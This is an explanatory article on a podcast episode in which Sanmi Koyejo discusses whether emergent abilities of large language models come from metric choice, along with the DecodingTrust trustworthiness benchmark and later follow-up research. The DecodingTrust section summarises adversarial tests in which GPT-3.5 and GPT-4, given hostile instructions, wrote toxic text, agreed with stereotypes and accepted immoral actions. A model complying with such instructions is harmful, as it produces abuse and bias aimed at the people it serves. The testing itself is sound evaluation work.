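# Sanmi Koyejo on the TWIML AI Podcast: are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?

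## The episode, its two papers and the meaning of "emergent ability"

*Are Emergent Behaviors in LLMs an Illusion?* is episode 671 of the TWIML AI Podcast, an interview programme about machine learning. It came out on 12 February 2024 and lasts about 66 minutes. The host, Sam Charrington, talks with Sanmi Koyejo, an assistant professor of computer science at Stanford University, about two papers that Koyejo and colleagues published in 2023. Both papers are about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues.

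The first paper is about the widely reported observation that some abilities seem to appear suddenly as developers build larger language models, at sizes nobody foresaw. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue that these jumps come mainly from how researchers score the models. For the second paper, *DecodingTrust*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models for toxic language, leaks of private data and six other kinds of failure. Koyejo and Rylan Schaeffer, a Stanford graduate student, worked on both papers.

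TWIML AI files the conversation under its "NeurIPS 2024 series", but both papers are from the 2023 conference. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is one of the field's main annual meetings. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards* (Globerson, Saenko and colleagues, 2023) lists the mirage paper as one of two outstanding papers in the main track and DecodingTrust as the outstanding benchmark paper. The conference received 13,300 submissions that year.

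The episode's page has a summary and a list of links but no transcript. According to the summary, Koyejo describes how "nonlinear" metrics, under which a small improvement in a model can produce a large change in its score, create the illusion that a model is rapidly gaining new capabilities, while linear metrics show the expected smooth improvement. The page links to a rebuttal, "Common arguments regarding emergent abilities", by Jason Wei, a leading proponent of the idea that Koyejo disputes. Koyejo had worked on the choice of metric before this dispute, and the page also links to episode 352, in which he discussed metric elicitation, or ways of finding out which measure of performance people actually want.

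### DecodingTrust

OpenAI kept updating its models, so Wang and colleagues tested fixed versions of GPT-3.5 (1 March 2023) and GPT-4 (14 March 2023). They divided trustworthiness into eight dimensions and gave each model an overall score out of 100 for each dimension, where higher is better.

| Dimension | What the tests look for | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Avoiding rude or hateful text | 47.0 | 41.0 |
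| Stereotype bias | Refusing to agree with stereotypes | 87.0 | 77.0 |
| Adversarial robustness | Right answers on deliberately altered inputs | 56.7 | 64.0 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Coping with unusual styles and recent events | 73.6 | 87.6 |
| Robustness to adversarial demonstrations | Resisting misleading examples in the prompt | 81.3 | 77.9 |
| Privacy | Keeping personal data private | 70.1 | 66.1 |
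| Machine ethics | Recognising immoral actions | 86.4 | 76.6 |
| Fairness | Similar predictions across groups, such as men and women | 77.6 | 63.7 |

The tests cover ordinary conditions, where the model gets a standard task and a neutral instruction to be a helpful assistant, and adversarial conditions, where someone tries to make it fail, for instance through hostile instructions or misleading examples.

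The models can behave very differently under ordinary and hostile instructions. When given harmless passages to continue and an ordinary instruction, GPT-4 wrote something toxic at least once in 25 attempts for 0.3% of the passages, and GPT-3.5 did so for 1.2%. Under a hostile instruction, these figures rose to 100% for GPT-4 and 99% for GPT-3.5. On stereotypes, both models scored 99 in ordinary conditions, but when the instructions told them to be biased, GPT-3.5 fell to 64 and GPT-4 to 40. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 did worse because it follows instructions more precisely, including bad ones. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that failures are hard to explain because OpenAI has not published the training data.

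GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on most standard benchmarks, but GPT-3.5 has the higher overall score on six of the eight dimensions because those scores combine ordinary and adversarial tests. In machine ethics, for example, GPT-4 judged 96.1% of ordinary cases correctly without any worked examples, compared with 92.7% for GPT-3.5. Under hostile prompts, however, GPT-4 accepted immoral actions 54.5% of the time, compared with 19.9% for GPT-3.5. Adversarial tests make up half of the machine ethics score, and without them GPT-4 would have scored higher.

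These results cover two models from early 2023. *From Interpretability to Control* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) counts DecodingTrust among the first broad tests of its kind. It describes how research has since moved towards truthfulness, which was not one of the eight dimensions, and towards keeping control of systems that act for their users. Koyejo's own view of testing is broadly in line with this shift. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, argues that fixed benchmarks are a doubtful guide to performance in real use.

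### Tokens, loss and metrics

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token.

Researchers measure how good these predictions are with the cross-entropy loss. They take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, compute the negative logarithm of that probability, and average the result over many tokens:

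loss = average of −log(probability of the correct token)

If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, the loss at that step is about 0.11. At a probability of 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 2.30. Lower is better, and a model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. The loss also reflects partial progress. Raising the correct token's probability from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers the loss from 2.30 to 1.20, even if the model still gives another token a higher probability.

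Loss falls very regularly as scale increases. Scale can mean the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the amount of training data or the computing power used in training. Researchers fit a formula, called a scaling law, to this fall. It is often a power law, in which every tenfold increase in scale multiplies the loss by the same factor. If that factor were 0.8, a loss of 3.0 would drop to 2.4 after one tenfold increase and to 1.92 after the next. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that such curves hold across more than seven orders of magnitude. A developer can therefore train several small models, fit the curve and make a decent forecast of the loss of a model too expensive to build as an experiment.

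Most people, though, want to know whether a model can add, translate or answer questions about Persian texts, and few care about loss for its own sake. To test these abilities, researchers give the model a set of tasks and score its answers using a rule called a metric. Exact string match, a strict and very common metric, gives 1 if the whole answer is right and 0 otherwise. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* illustrates this with the sum 100 plus 278. An answer of 376 is much closer than −9.34, but both score 0 because neither is 378.

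Scores of this kind are called downstream performance. A larger model's loss is fairly predictable, but it is much less clear that its downstream performance is. The discussion of emergent abilities concerns this uncertainty.

### The definition of an emergent ability

Wei and colleagues trace their idea of emergence to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, and to the general idea that a change in quantity can bring about a change in kind. They define it more narrowly for language models, calling an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They conclude that nobody could have predicted such an ability simply by extrapolating from the smaller models.

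This definition does not strictly require an ability to appear suddenly. An ability that improved slowly from zero over a hundredfold increase in scale would still meet it, because the ability would be absent in small models and present in large ones. The idea of suddenness comes from the graphs that accompany the definition, in which performance stays close to random guessing until scale reaches some threshold, then rises well above chance. Wei and colleagues compare this to a phase transition, such as water turning to ice.

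The standard example is arithmetic. Quanta Magazine reports that small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA could not do three-digit addition, but GPT-3 suddenly could at 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA could at 68 billion. The test that Wei and colleagues plot also includes three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Scores had stayed near zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, so the smaller models' results gave little reason to expect that larger ones would succeed.

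Thirteen billion parameters is the size of the smallest GPT-3 model in the series that did clearly better than chance on the addition test. Each point on the graph is a separate model, so the rise could have begun anywhere between that size and the next smaller one. The size also varies between model families, since LaMDA needed about five times as many parameters for the same test. Wei and colleagues do not claim that the threshold is fixed, and they expect that better training data could bring an ability out in a smaller model.

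A less famous case better shows what they mean by unpredictable. Word in Context tests whether a model understands what a word means in context. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it after seeing one example, even at its full 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected the model's design or the way they had trained it, and suggested trying a different kind of model. Google then scaled up PaLM, a model of the same basic kind as GPT-3, to 540 billion parameters, and it performed above chance without the redesign. Even GPT-3's developers had not foreseen that more scale would be enough.

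Many such cases come from BIG-bench, a collection of 204 test tasks assembled by 450 researchers. Quanta Magazine reports that on most of the tasks, performance improved smoothly and predictably as models grew. But there were enough exceptions to attract attention. Wei and colleagues also count techniques as emergent if they help only large models. Getting a model to write out its intermediate steps, for example, beat ordinary prompting only at around 100 billion parameters.

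Schaeffer and colleagues summarize the literature as giving emergent abilities two properties, sharpness and unpredictability. An ability is sharp if performance goes from almost nothing to good over a small range of scale, and unpredictable if nobody could have told from smaller models at what scale this would happen. The two are usually discussed together, but either can occur without the other, so an argument that removes one does not necessarily remove the other. For example, water freezes abruptly but at a predictable temperature. An ability might also improve gradually after first appearing at a scale that no one had guessed.

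The two camps also use the word slightly differently. In AIhub's *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024), Brando Miranda, the mirage paper's second author, explains that his group means "an unpredictable and sharp jump in some metric" as models grow, whereas Wei's definition is about an ability. If emergence is a jump in a score, showing that the jump disappears under another score largely explains it away. If it is the arrival of an ability, researchers must first decide which score captures that ability, which is harder to settle by experiment.

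The question mattered in practice to people working on AI safety. If abilities can appear without warning, a larger model might have a dangerous one that showed no sign of emerging in tests of smaller models. This worry had reached the wider public by the spring of 2023. Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) quotes an open letter, signed by more than 1,000 people from the technology world, that called for a six-month pause in the race to "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities".

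Koyejo thinks the surprise has been overstated. "The transition is much more predictable than people give it credit for," he told Quanta Magazine in February 2024, the month of the podcast. He added that strong claims of emergence depend as much on the choice of measurement as on "what the models are doing". This is milder than the word "mirage" in his paper's title, because it gives equal weight to the models' behavior. No one in the dispute, including Koyejo, denies that large models can do things that small ones cannot. The dispute is about whether abilities improve suddenly and unpredictably as models grow, or only appear to.

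Koyejo credits the idea to Schaeffer, who had noticed that a model's performance seemed to change with the method of measuring it. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that this struck him during a lecture on emergent abilities, where many of the examples relied on a few very specific ways of scoring. Miranda remembers a class in which the students, led by Schaeffer, kept questioning the professors and were not satisfied with the answers. For addition, the researchers' alternative was to give partial credit. Koyejo said one can measure how well the model predicts the first digit, then the second, then the third, rather than only whether the whole sum is right.

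## How the choice of metric can create a jump

The contrast between nonlinear and linear metrics that Koyejo draws on the TWIML AI Podcast comes from a short calculation by Schaeffer and colleagues.

### From a smooth loss to a steep score

The calculation assumes that the loss on a task falls smoothly with the number of parameters, N. For illustration, Schaeffer and colleagues use a power law:

loss = (N/c)^α

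Here c is a positive constant and α is negative, so the loss shrinks as N grows. The argument would hold for any smooth, predictable fall in loss.

For a single token, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Rearranging this gives

p = exp(−loss) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

so p climbs smoothly towards 1 as models grow. When the loss is an average over many tokens, p is best read as the chance of getting a typical token right.

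The metric comes in at the next step. Suppose that the correct answer is L tokens long and that a researcher uses exact match, so all of them must be right. If every token has the same chance p, and an error in one token makes an error in the next neither more nor less likely, then

chance that the whole answer is right ≈ p^L

A researcher could instead use token edit distance, which counts the tokens that one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. If the answer has the right length, this is just the number of wrong tokens, and on average

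expected number of wrong tokens ≈ L(1 − p)

This second formula is a straight line in p, while the first is a steep curve. For an answer of five tokens, they give:

| Chance p of a correct token | Whole answer right | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.1% | 3.75 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.05 |

If each token is a digit, a model with p = 0.5 gets half of the digits right, whereas guessing would get a tenth right. Someone who looked only at the middle column might still conclude that the model cannot do the task.

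The steepness of the curve explains why a score might rise sharply, but the curve has no break in it, and anyone who can predict p can predict p^L. A model predicted to reach p = 0.9 should get about 59% of five-token answers right. The prediction of p has to be accurate, though, because a forecast of 0.85 instead of 0.9 would put exact match at 44%.

For an answer of L tokens, raising p to the power L multiplies (N/c)^α by L, which is the same as choosing a larger c. On a graph with a logarithmic axis for N, the exact-match curve for five-token answers is therefore the single-token curve moved to the right, with its shape unchanged. If quadrupling the parameters halved the loss, for example, a model would need 25 times as many parameters to get five tokens right as often as a smaller model gets one. More of the small models then sit on the flat part of the curve, near zero. Miranda told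 AIhub that even one-token answers should show a sharp rise and that longer answers make it worse, but in this formula longer answers move the rise to larger models without making it steeper.

Wei and colleagues had already found some support for the assumption about loss. They looked at six BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA models' scores jumped. Among models of up to about 27 billion parameters, scores stayed close to random while the loss on the correct answers kept falling. On the three tasks where models had to write out an answer, however, the loss curve also bent at the scale where the score jumped.

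### Tests that are too small to see progress

A model with p = 0.25 gets about one five-token answer in a thousand completely right, so it has roughly a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. A much worse model that guesses digits at random would almost certainly score zero too. Schaeffer and colleagues describe this as a problem of resolution, because a test of 100 questions cannot measure an accuracy below 1%. Edit distance would easily separate the two models, since they would average 3.75 and 4.5 wrong tokens.

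A shortage of large models can add to the impression of a jump. If exact match rises from 3% to 95% between one model and the next largest, the graph shows a sudden jump, even if models of intermediate size might have shown a gradual rise.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured success rates at a much finer resolution. Instead of adding questions, they had each model answer the same question repeatedly until it got one or two answers right, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts. They then estimated the success rate by dividing the number of correct answers by the number of attempts. In models of 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, they could detect success rates of around 1 in 100,000, and the rates rose steadily with model size.

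They then used the progress that better resolution revealed in small models, which ordinary tests score as zero, to predict the results of the largest. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, they predicted a success rate of 5.987%, and the actual rate was 5.990%. For a second series of models, they predicted 4.40%, and the actual rate was 4.28%. The method was less accurate on Emoji Movie, a BIG-bench task that researchers had cited as emergent, where it predicted 0.31% and the model achieved 0.26%. On five of eight tasks that required models to pick up unusual patterns from examples, success rates rose faster and faster as models grew, and the scaling law could not fit the results.

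### The assumption that errors are independent

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the tokens of an answer are not independent. They assume independence anyway because the resulting curves resemble the published ones.

The general argument doesn't require the tokens to be independent. The probability of a whole answer is always the probability of the first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end, which is how Hu and colleagues write the calculation. If each of these probabilities rises smoothly with scale, their product does too.

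The specific formula p^L is less reliable. Suppose a model gets every digit right on half of the questions and has an independent 50% chance of getting each digit right on the other half. Its average p is 0.75, so the formula predicts that it will get 24% of five-digit answers fully right. It actually gets about 52% right, because its errors are concentrated in the hard questions.

More recent experiments are also evidence against the formula. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight kinds of long, repetitive task, such as multiplying numbers and reversing lists, using about 200,000 prompts. A fixed error rate per token fit the results poorly, and their analysis suggests that errors within an answer are correlated. They got a better fit with a formula in which accuracy stays close to 100% on short tasks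 and then falls as tasks get longer.

Their formula failed completely on one combination of task and model, ordinary addition with Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the errors were erratic. They suspect that the model uses different methods for numbers of different lengths, and the formula fit once they told the model which method to use. These experiments varied the length of the task, not the size of the model, so they do not show whether accuracy rises smoothly with scale. They do suggest that p^L is a rough illustration that can't be used to predict exact scores.

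### Why multiple choice needs a separate argument

In 2022, Wei and colleagues acknowledged that exact-match scoring of long answers could hide gradual progress, but they called this at best an incomplete explanation, because performance also jumps on classification tasks. A multiple-choice test does not require the model to get a long string of tokens right, so p^L does not apply.

Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring is abrupt in another way. A question scores 1 if the model gives the correct option a higher probability than any other, and 0 otherwise. With two options, raising the correct option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which is the squared error of the model's probabilities, only falls from 0.26 to 0.24 in the simple form that the paper uses for two options.

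This explains a jump on one question, but a benchmark reports the average over many. If the models cross the threshold at very different scales on different questions, the average will rise gradually even though the score on each question jumps. The average will jump only if many of those jumps happen at similar scales. This could happen if the questions are about equally hard for the models, but an abrupt metric does not guarantee it.

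On three multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues plotted the average log-probabilities of the right and wrong options. The two moved together in smaller models, then separated at a certain scale, and accuracy rose substantially as they separated. This fits with many questions crossing the threshold at around the same model size, but it doesn't explain why the separation happens at that scale, which a forecaster would need to know.

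The multiple-choice format also limits the benefit of better resolution. On questions with four options, random guessing gives a score of about 25%. Hu and colleagues exclude multiple-choice tests from their method because noise from lucky guesses can hide small improvements.

### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3, including InstructGPT versions, because the public could query these models and earlier papers had emphasized their arithmetic abilities. In March 2023, the models were available in four sizes: 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The researchers had the models multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt.

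Koyejo and his coauthors scored the same outputs in two ways. Under exact match, performance jumped when the correct answer had four or five digits. Under token edit distance, they report smooth and predictable improvement. Since the outputs were the same, the difference between the graphs could come only from the scoring. Longer answers also lowered performance roughly as the formulas predict. Each extra digit reduced exact-match accuracy by a similar factor and added a roughly constant number of errors.

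The researchers then generated more test questions to improve the resolution. All the models now did better than chance on both tasks, even under exact match.

The comparison of metrics is convincing for the models tested, but four models are very few for establishing that a curve is smooth, and the largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) point out irregularities in several of the edit-distance curves. They also note that the mirage paper claims only a "qualitative" match between its formula and the results, with no statistical test of the fit.

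Berti and colleagues also object that the graphs for the larger test use a logarithmic axis for accuracy, which can make a big rise look gentle. On the longer answers, accuracy still goes from below 10% in the smaller models to nearly 100% in the largest. They are right that this is a large jump, and the claim in the paper's caption that emergent abilities "evaporate" with better statistics is too strong. The extra questions show that the smaller models had some ability all along, but they do not make exact match rise less steeply, and according to the formula they should not.

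### Counting jumps across BIG-bench

Other companies had not opened their models to the public, so Schaeffer and colleagues used published BIG-bench results for a wider test. They reasoned that a jump caused by the model and the task should appear under any reasonable metric, while one caused by the scoring should appear mainly under nonlinear or discontinuous metrics.

The researchers looked for possible jumps using an emergence score devised by BIG-bench's creators. It divides the gap between a model family's best and worst results by the median change from one model size to the next. Of the 39 preferred metrics for BIG-bench tasks, at most 5 showed possible emergence. The researchers also checked cases that Jason Wei had labelled by hand as emergent. These cases appeared under only 4 of the 39 metrics, and more than 92% of them appeared under two, exact string match and multiple-choice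 grade. Schaeffer described such metrics to Stanford HAI as "very harsh judges".

The first count depends on the cut-off for the emergence score. Berti and colleagues report that it was 100, which they consider too strict. In their example, four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The emergence score is the range (85 points) divided by the median step (10 points), which is only 8.5, although most people would see a jump. A lower cut-off might add more metrics to the list.

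Wei's hand-labelled cases avoid this problem, but the 92% figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-bench tasks that use exact match or multiple choice. If most tasks use those two metrics, most of the jumps would fall under them even if the metric made no difference.

Rescoring the same models is a more direct test, and BIG-bench made this possible for LaMDA by releasing its outputs. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA's performance jumped under multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score. The jumps disappeared. This is good evidence that the metric created the jumps on those tasks, but they rescored only three, and Berti and colleagues argue that one of them, matching Swahili and English proverbs, had not shown a jump in the first place.

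Some jumps might also be due to chance. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which gives around 88,000 possible combinations. (The paper puts the total at about a million, apparently by mistake.) If one combination in a thousand looked like a jump by chance, a search through all of them would find about 88. Many combinations cannot occur, since a metric for gender bias does not apply to an arithmetic task, but a search through fewer combinations could still find some chance jumps. Chance is a less likely explanation for a jump that recurs in separate model families, as the arithmetic jump did in GPT-3 and LaMDA.

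### Creating jumps in vision models

In the last test, Schaeffer and colleagues reversed the argument. They knew of no reports of abrupt new abilities in models that process images, so they tried to make such abilities appear by changing only the metric.

The researchers began with autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. As these networks grew, the average error in the reconstructed images fell smoothly. The researchers then defined a new metric, the share of images with an error below a fixed cut-off. With some cut-offs, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly in larger networks.

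Requiring several correct answers at once also produced an apparent jump. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, improved steadily at classifying single handwritten characters, but their scores appeared to jump when the researchers gave credit only for getting every character in a sequence right. The same happened with an older type of image network on sets of handwritten digits.

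Miranda compares this to an experiment that changes a single variable and observes the effect. It shows that a metric can create a jump where the underlying improvement is smooth, but not that the famous jumps in language models arose this way, because the researchers chose the metrics, and in one case the cut-off, to get the effect. The rescored GPT-3 and LaMDA results are more relevant to that question, but they cover only a handful of tasks.

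### The limits that the paper sets

The paper's May 2023 preprint described the choice of metric as "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. The version published at NeurIPS made the more cautious claim that it was "possibly responsible for some" of the emergent abilities that researchers had claimed. Both versions state that language models may still be capable of emergent abilities.

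According to the published version, the researchers could not query Google's PaLM or DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla and rescore their answers, because the models were private. They therefore could not examine PaLM's unexpected success on Word in Context, for example. They also accept that the best metric may depend on what people want from a model. Human judgments might themselves have thresholds, but the researchers knew of no studies that had measured this.

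Schaeffer and colleagues write that some abilities might appear abruptly, while others only seem to because of the metric. One possible explanation for a real jump is that the power law governing performance can break at some scale and continue along a different curve. Another is that models learn language as a collection of separate subtasks, so a larger model may be the first to have learned every subtask that a particular ability requires. Schaeffer and colleagues find the second idea very interesting, and they do not see the first as competing with their own explanation.

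## Objections: when the exact answer matters and when jumps remain

Some critics of the mirage argument accept that partial-credit scores rise smoothly, but say these scores measure the wrong thing. Others say some jumps remain even under smoother measures.

### Does partial credit measure the ability?

Jason Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, gives the example of 15 + 23. Anyone who asks ChatGPT for this sum wants only 38. Wei thinks that giving 37 partial credit for being closer than −2.591 doesn't help test whether a model can add, and that any rule for awarding such credit would be arbitrary. He also points out that researchers work to improve whatever a benchmark rewards, so it should reward what people want.

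Berti and colleagues show that partial credit can give odd results. The answer to 4237 + 5487 is 9724. If each digit is a token, an answer of 2724 has an edit distance of only one, although it is off by 7,000. An answer of 9699 scores worse because three digits are wrong, although it is off by only 25. This is a fair criticism of edit distance as a test of arithmetic. It weakens the mirage argument less, because that argument requires only a measure of how the models' outputs change with scale.

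Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* compares emergent abilities to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises steeply. Many useful tasks resemble the hurdle, because one mistake can ruin a long chain of reasoning. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete about 12% of 20-step tasks. At 99% per step, it will complete about 82%.

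Schaeffer and colleagues can accept most of this. They write that "a task and a metric are distinct and meaningful choices" in the design of a benchmark. Addition is a task, and exact match is one way to score it. People who care only about fully correct sums have good reason to use exact match, but they can't infer from a jump in the score that the model has changed abruptly. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) interprets the argument similarly: if people call an ability emergent because it is unpredictable, a metric that makes it predictable removes their reason for doing so.

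Wei concedes that some tasks improve smoothly under other metrics, and that accuracy itself might rise smoothly if developers trained models of every intermediate size. His concern is that performance stays flat below some size, so researchers can't predict the rise by extending the flat part of the curve. He would consider a metric that improves smoothly very significant if researchers could use it to predict the exact-match score, but he had seen no substantial evidence of this when he wrote.

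Both sides can therefore agree that exact-match scores sometimes rise steeply. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about prediction, which depends partly on whether researchers can find the smooth measure in advance. Edit distance is an easy choice for addition. For a more complex task, people may not know how to break it into simpler, predictable parts until they have solved it, according to a post on Windows on Theory. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the mirage paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when. She is right about the timing, because the paper's formula can't give a date or model size without a forecast of the loss on the task. But the paper does identify the kind of metric that tends to jump.

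### Jumps under gentler measures

Alex Tamkin, a research scientist at Anthropic, praised the paper's analysis of multistep tasks but told Quanta Magazine, "We can't say that all of these jumps are a mirage." He said earlier research shows jumps even in one-step predictions and under continuous metrics.

Wei offers two kinds of example. The first is a task in which LaMDA models convert text from the International Phonetic Alphabet, which spells words by their sound. The cross-entropy loss on this task has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend. This is a problem for the mirage argument, which assumes that loss falls smoothly, because exact match can exaggerate a bend in the loss but can't cause one.

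The second kind of example comes from metrics that give partial credit. Wei and colleagues rescored three written-answer tasks with BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which compare a model's answer with a reference text. Performance still rose sharply at the same scale. This is weaker evidence, because a metric can give partial credit and still penalize small errors heavily. In simulations of one version of ROUGE, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the score fell sharply when the chance of a wrong token rose only from 5% to 10%. BLEU normally rewards matching runs of up to four words, so one wrong word can break several matches.

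Berti and colleagues use these results to argue that some abilities are emergent under any metric, but two of their four examples are doubtful. One is modified arithmetic, where the answer is a single number, so a metric that compares whole words can give little partial credit. The other is a periodic table task, which Wei and colleagues themselves list among the tasks that improve smoothly. Berti and colleagues also propose counting emergence scores between 20 and 100, but that range would still exclude their own example of a jump.

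### A threshold in the training loss

Model size is an imperfect measure of how much a model has learned. The largest LaMDA model, for example, had 137 billion parameters and learned from about five times as much text as the 8.6-billion-parameter version. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted performance against training loss instead.

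The researchers trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on English and Chinese text, saved a copy of each about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the copies on 12 benchmarks. Copies with the same loss performed about equally well, regardless of size. Performance improved from the start on eight benchmarks, but on the other four it stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. These four were MMLU and C-Eval, which consist of multiple-choice exam questions in English and Chinese, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

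To check whether accuracy was creating the threshold, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The average probability of the correct option began to rise at about the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score began improving earlier, but they argue that this early improvement was not progress on the task.

Their reasoning depends on the score a model can get without knowing anything about the questions. Suppose there are four options, each correct equally often, and the Brier score adds up the squared errors for all four. A model that is always certain of option A will average 1.5, and one that gives every option a probability of 25% will score 0.75. Neither can tell right answers from wrong ones, so a fall from 1.5 to 0.75 may only mean a model has become less overconfident. On MMLU and C-Eval, the models did not score below 0.75 until the loss reached the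 threshold.

This also weakens the mirage paper's rescoring of LaMDA, in which jumps disappeared under the Brier score. Du and colleagues calculate that only the largest LaMDA model did better than an even spread of probabilities. They had to guess how the Stanford researchers had scaled the scores. If they guessed correctly, the smooth curves mostly show small models becoming less overconfident. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* says this shifts the debate from whether a metric is continuous to how its values compare with a suitable baseline.

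There is good evidence for a threshold, but performance doesn't necessarily jump there. Berti and colleagues write that performance "abruptly improved" below it, whereas Du and colleagues describe a gradual climb. Only the three main training runs showed this improvement, while 28 smaller models trained on up to 500 billion tokens stayed near chance on all four benchmarks. Du and colleagues also scored the word problems by exact match and didn't try continuous metrics on them.

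Plotting against loss changes the question as well. Wei and colleagues asked at what scale an ability appears, while Du and colleagues call an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. To convert their threshold into a model size, they use a scaling law for models trained on a fixed number of tokens:

loss = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

Here N is the number of parameters, L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches, and N₀ and α are positive constants. If an ability appears when the loss falls below a threshold η, the corresponding size is

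N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Suppose the loss has a floor of 1.8, a model with 1 billion parameters has a loss of 2.6, and each tenfold increase in size halves the distance to the floor. The loss will be 2.2 at 10 billion parameters and 2.0 at 100 billion. An improvement between losses of 2.2 and 2.0 is therefore spread over a tenfold range of sizes, and might look quite gradual on the usual graph. The size at which the ability appears is also hard to pin down. If the threshold were a loss of 2.1 instead of 2.2, the ability would appear at about 26 billion parameters instead of 10 billion.

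Another developer also cannot simply watch for a loss of 2.2, because the loss depends on the training text and on how the developer divides it into tokens. The same number can mean different things for different models.

### How luck in training affects the curves

Two models of the same size trained on the same data can turn out differently, because training starts from random parameter values and usually presents the data in a random order. Both depend on a number called the random seed. Because large models are expensive to train, most scaling graphs show only one training run at each size.

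In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers. They trained the models on numbers with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a low-accuracy cluster and a high-accuracy cluster. As models grew, accuracy rose smoothly for some random seeds and jumped suddenly for others.

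A simplified example shows why. Suppose every run scores either 5% or 95%, and a larger model only has a better chance of being in the successful group:

| Model size | Runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 14% | 5% |
| Medium | 40% | 41% | 5% |
| Large | 60% | 59% | 95% |
| Very large | 90% | 86% | 95% |

The average rises steadily, but no model scores anywhere near 41% or 59%. The most common score jumps between medium and large, although the chance of success rises less there than at the other two steps. Someone who trained one model of each size might see a jump at any step, or even a fall. An average can also jump without the successful runs getting any better. If the share of successful runs had risen from 10% to 90% in one step, the average would have risen from 14% to 86%.

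In the addition experiment, the most common accuracy jumped at a certain size, while the average and the share of successful runs mostly changed gradually. The main exception was the increase from two layers to three, when highly successful runs suddenly appeared. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the point where the model reaches the minimum capacity needed for the task. Most runs began to succeed only at larger sizes.

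Zhao and colleagues' results may also explain a pattern that Wei considers strong evidence of emergence, in which performance falls over several model sizes and then shoots up. Wei doubts that another metric would make such a curve smooth. Zhao and colleagues did 250 runs at each model size on a counting task, and average accuracy fell and then rose as they widened the models. The successful runs improved throughout, but the share of runs that succeeded fell for a while. It is unknown whether this happened in the large models that Wei cites.

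The clusters did not disappear under continuous metrics. For addition, Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the worst token in each answer. This measure is still demanding because one bad token determines the result, but they also found clusters in the ordinary loss on other tasks. In one experiment, small models learned to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule is to move "does" to the front, while a shortcut is to move the first auxiliary verb, "doesn't". Most six-layer models followed the correct rule almost every time, but some always used the shortcut.

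They also tested Qwen2.5, a language model with 500 million parameters. Training it from scratch many times would have taken too much computing, so they made 80 versions by randomising its last attention layer and its output layer. They then trained each version on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, some versions scored close to 0% on MMLU and others scored 25% or more. Their losses on MMLU also formed clusters, and a statistical test rejected a single cluster (p < 0.001). With the same mixture, all 80 versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model did about as well as random guessing or better.

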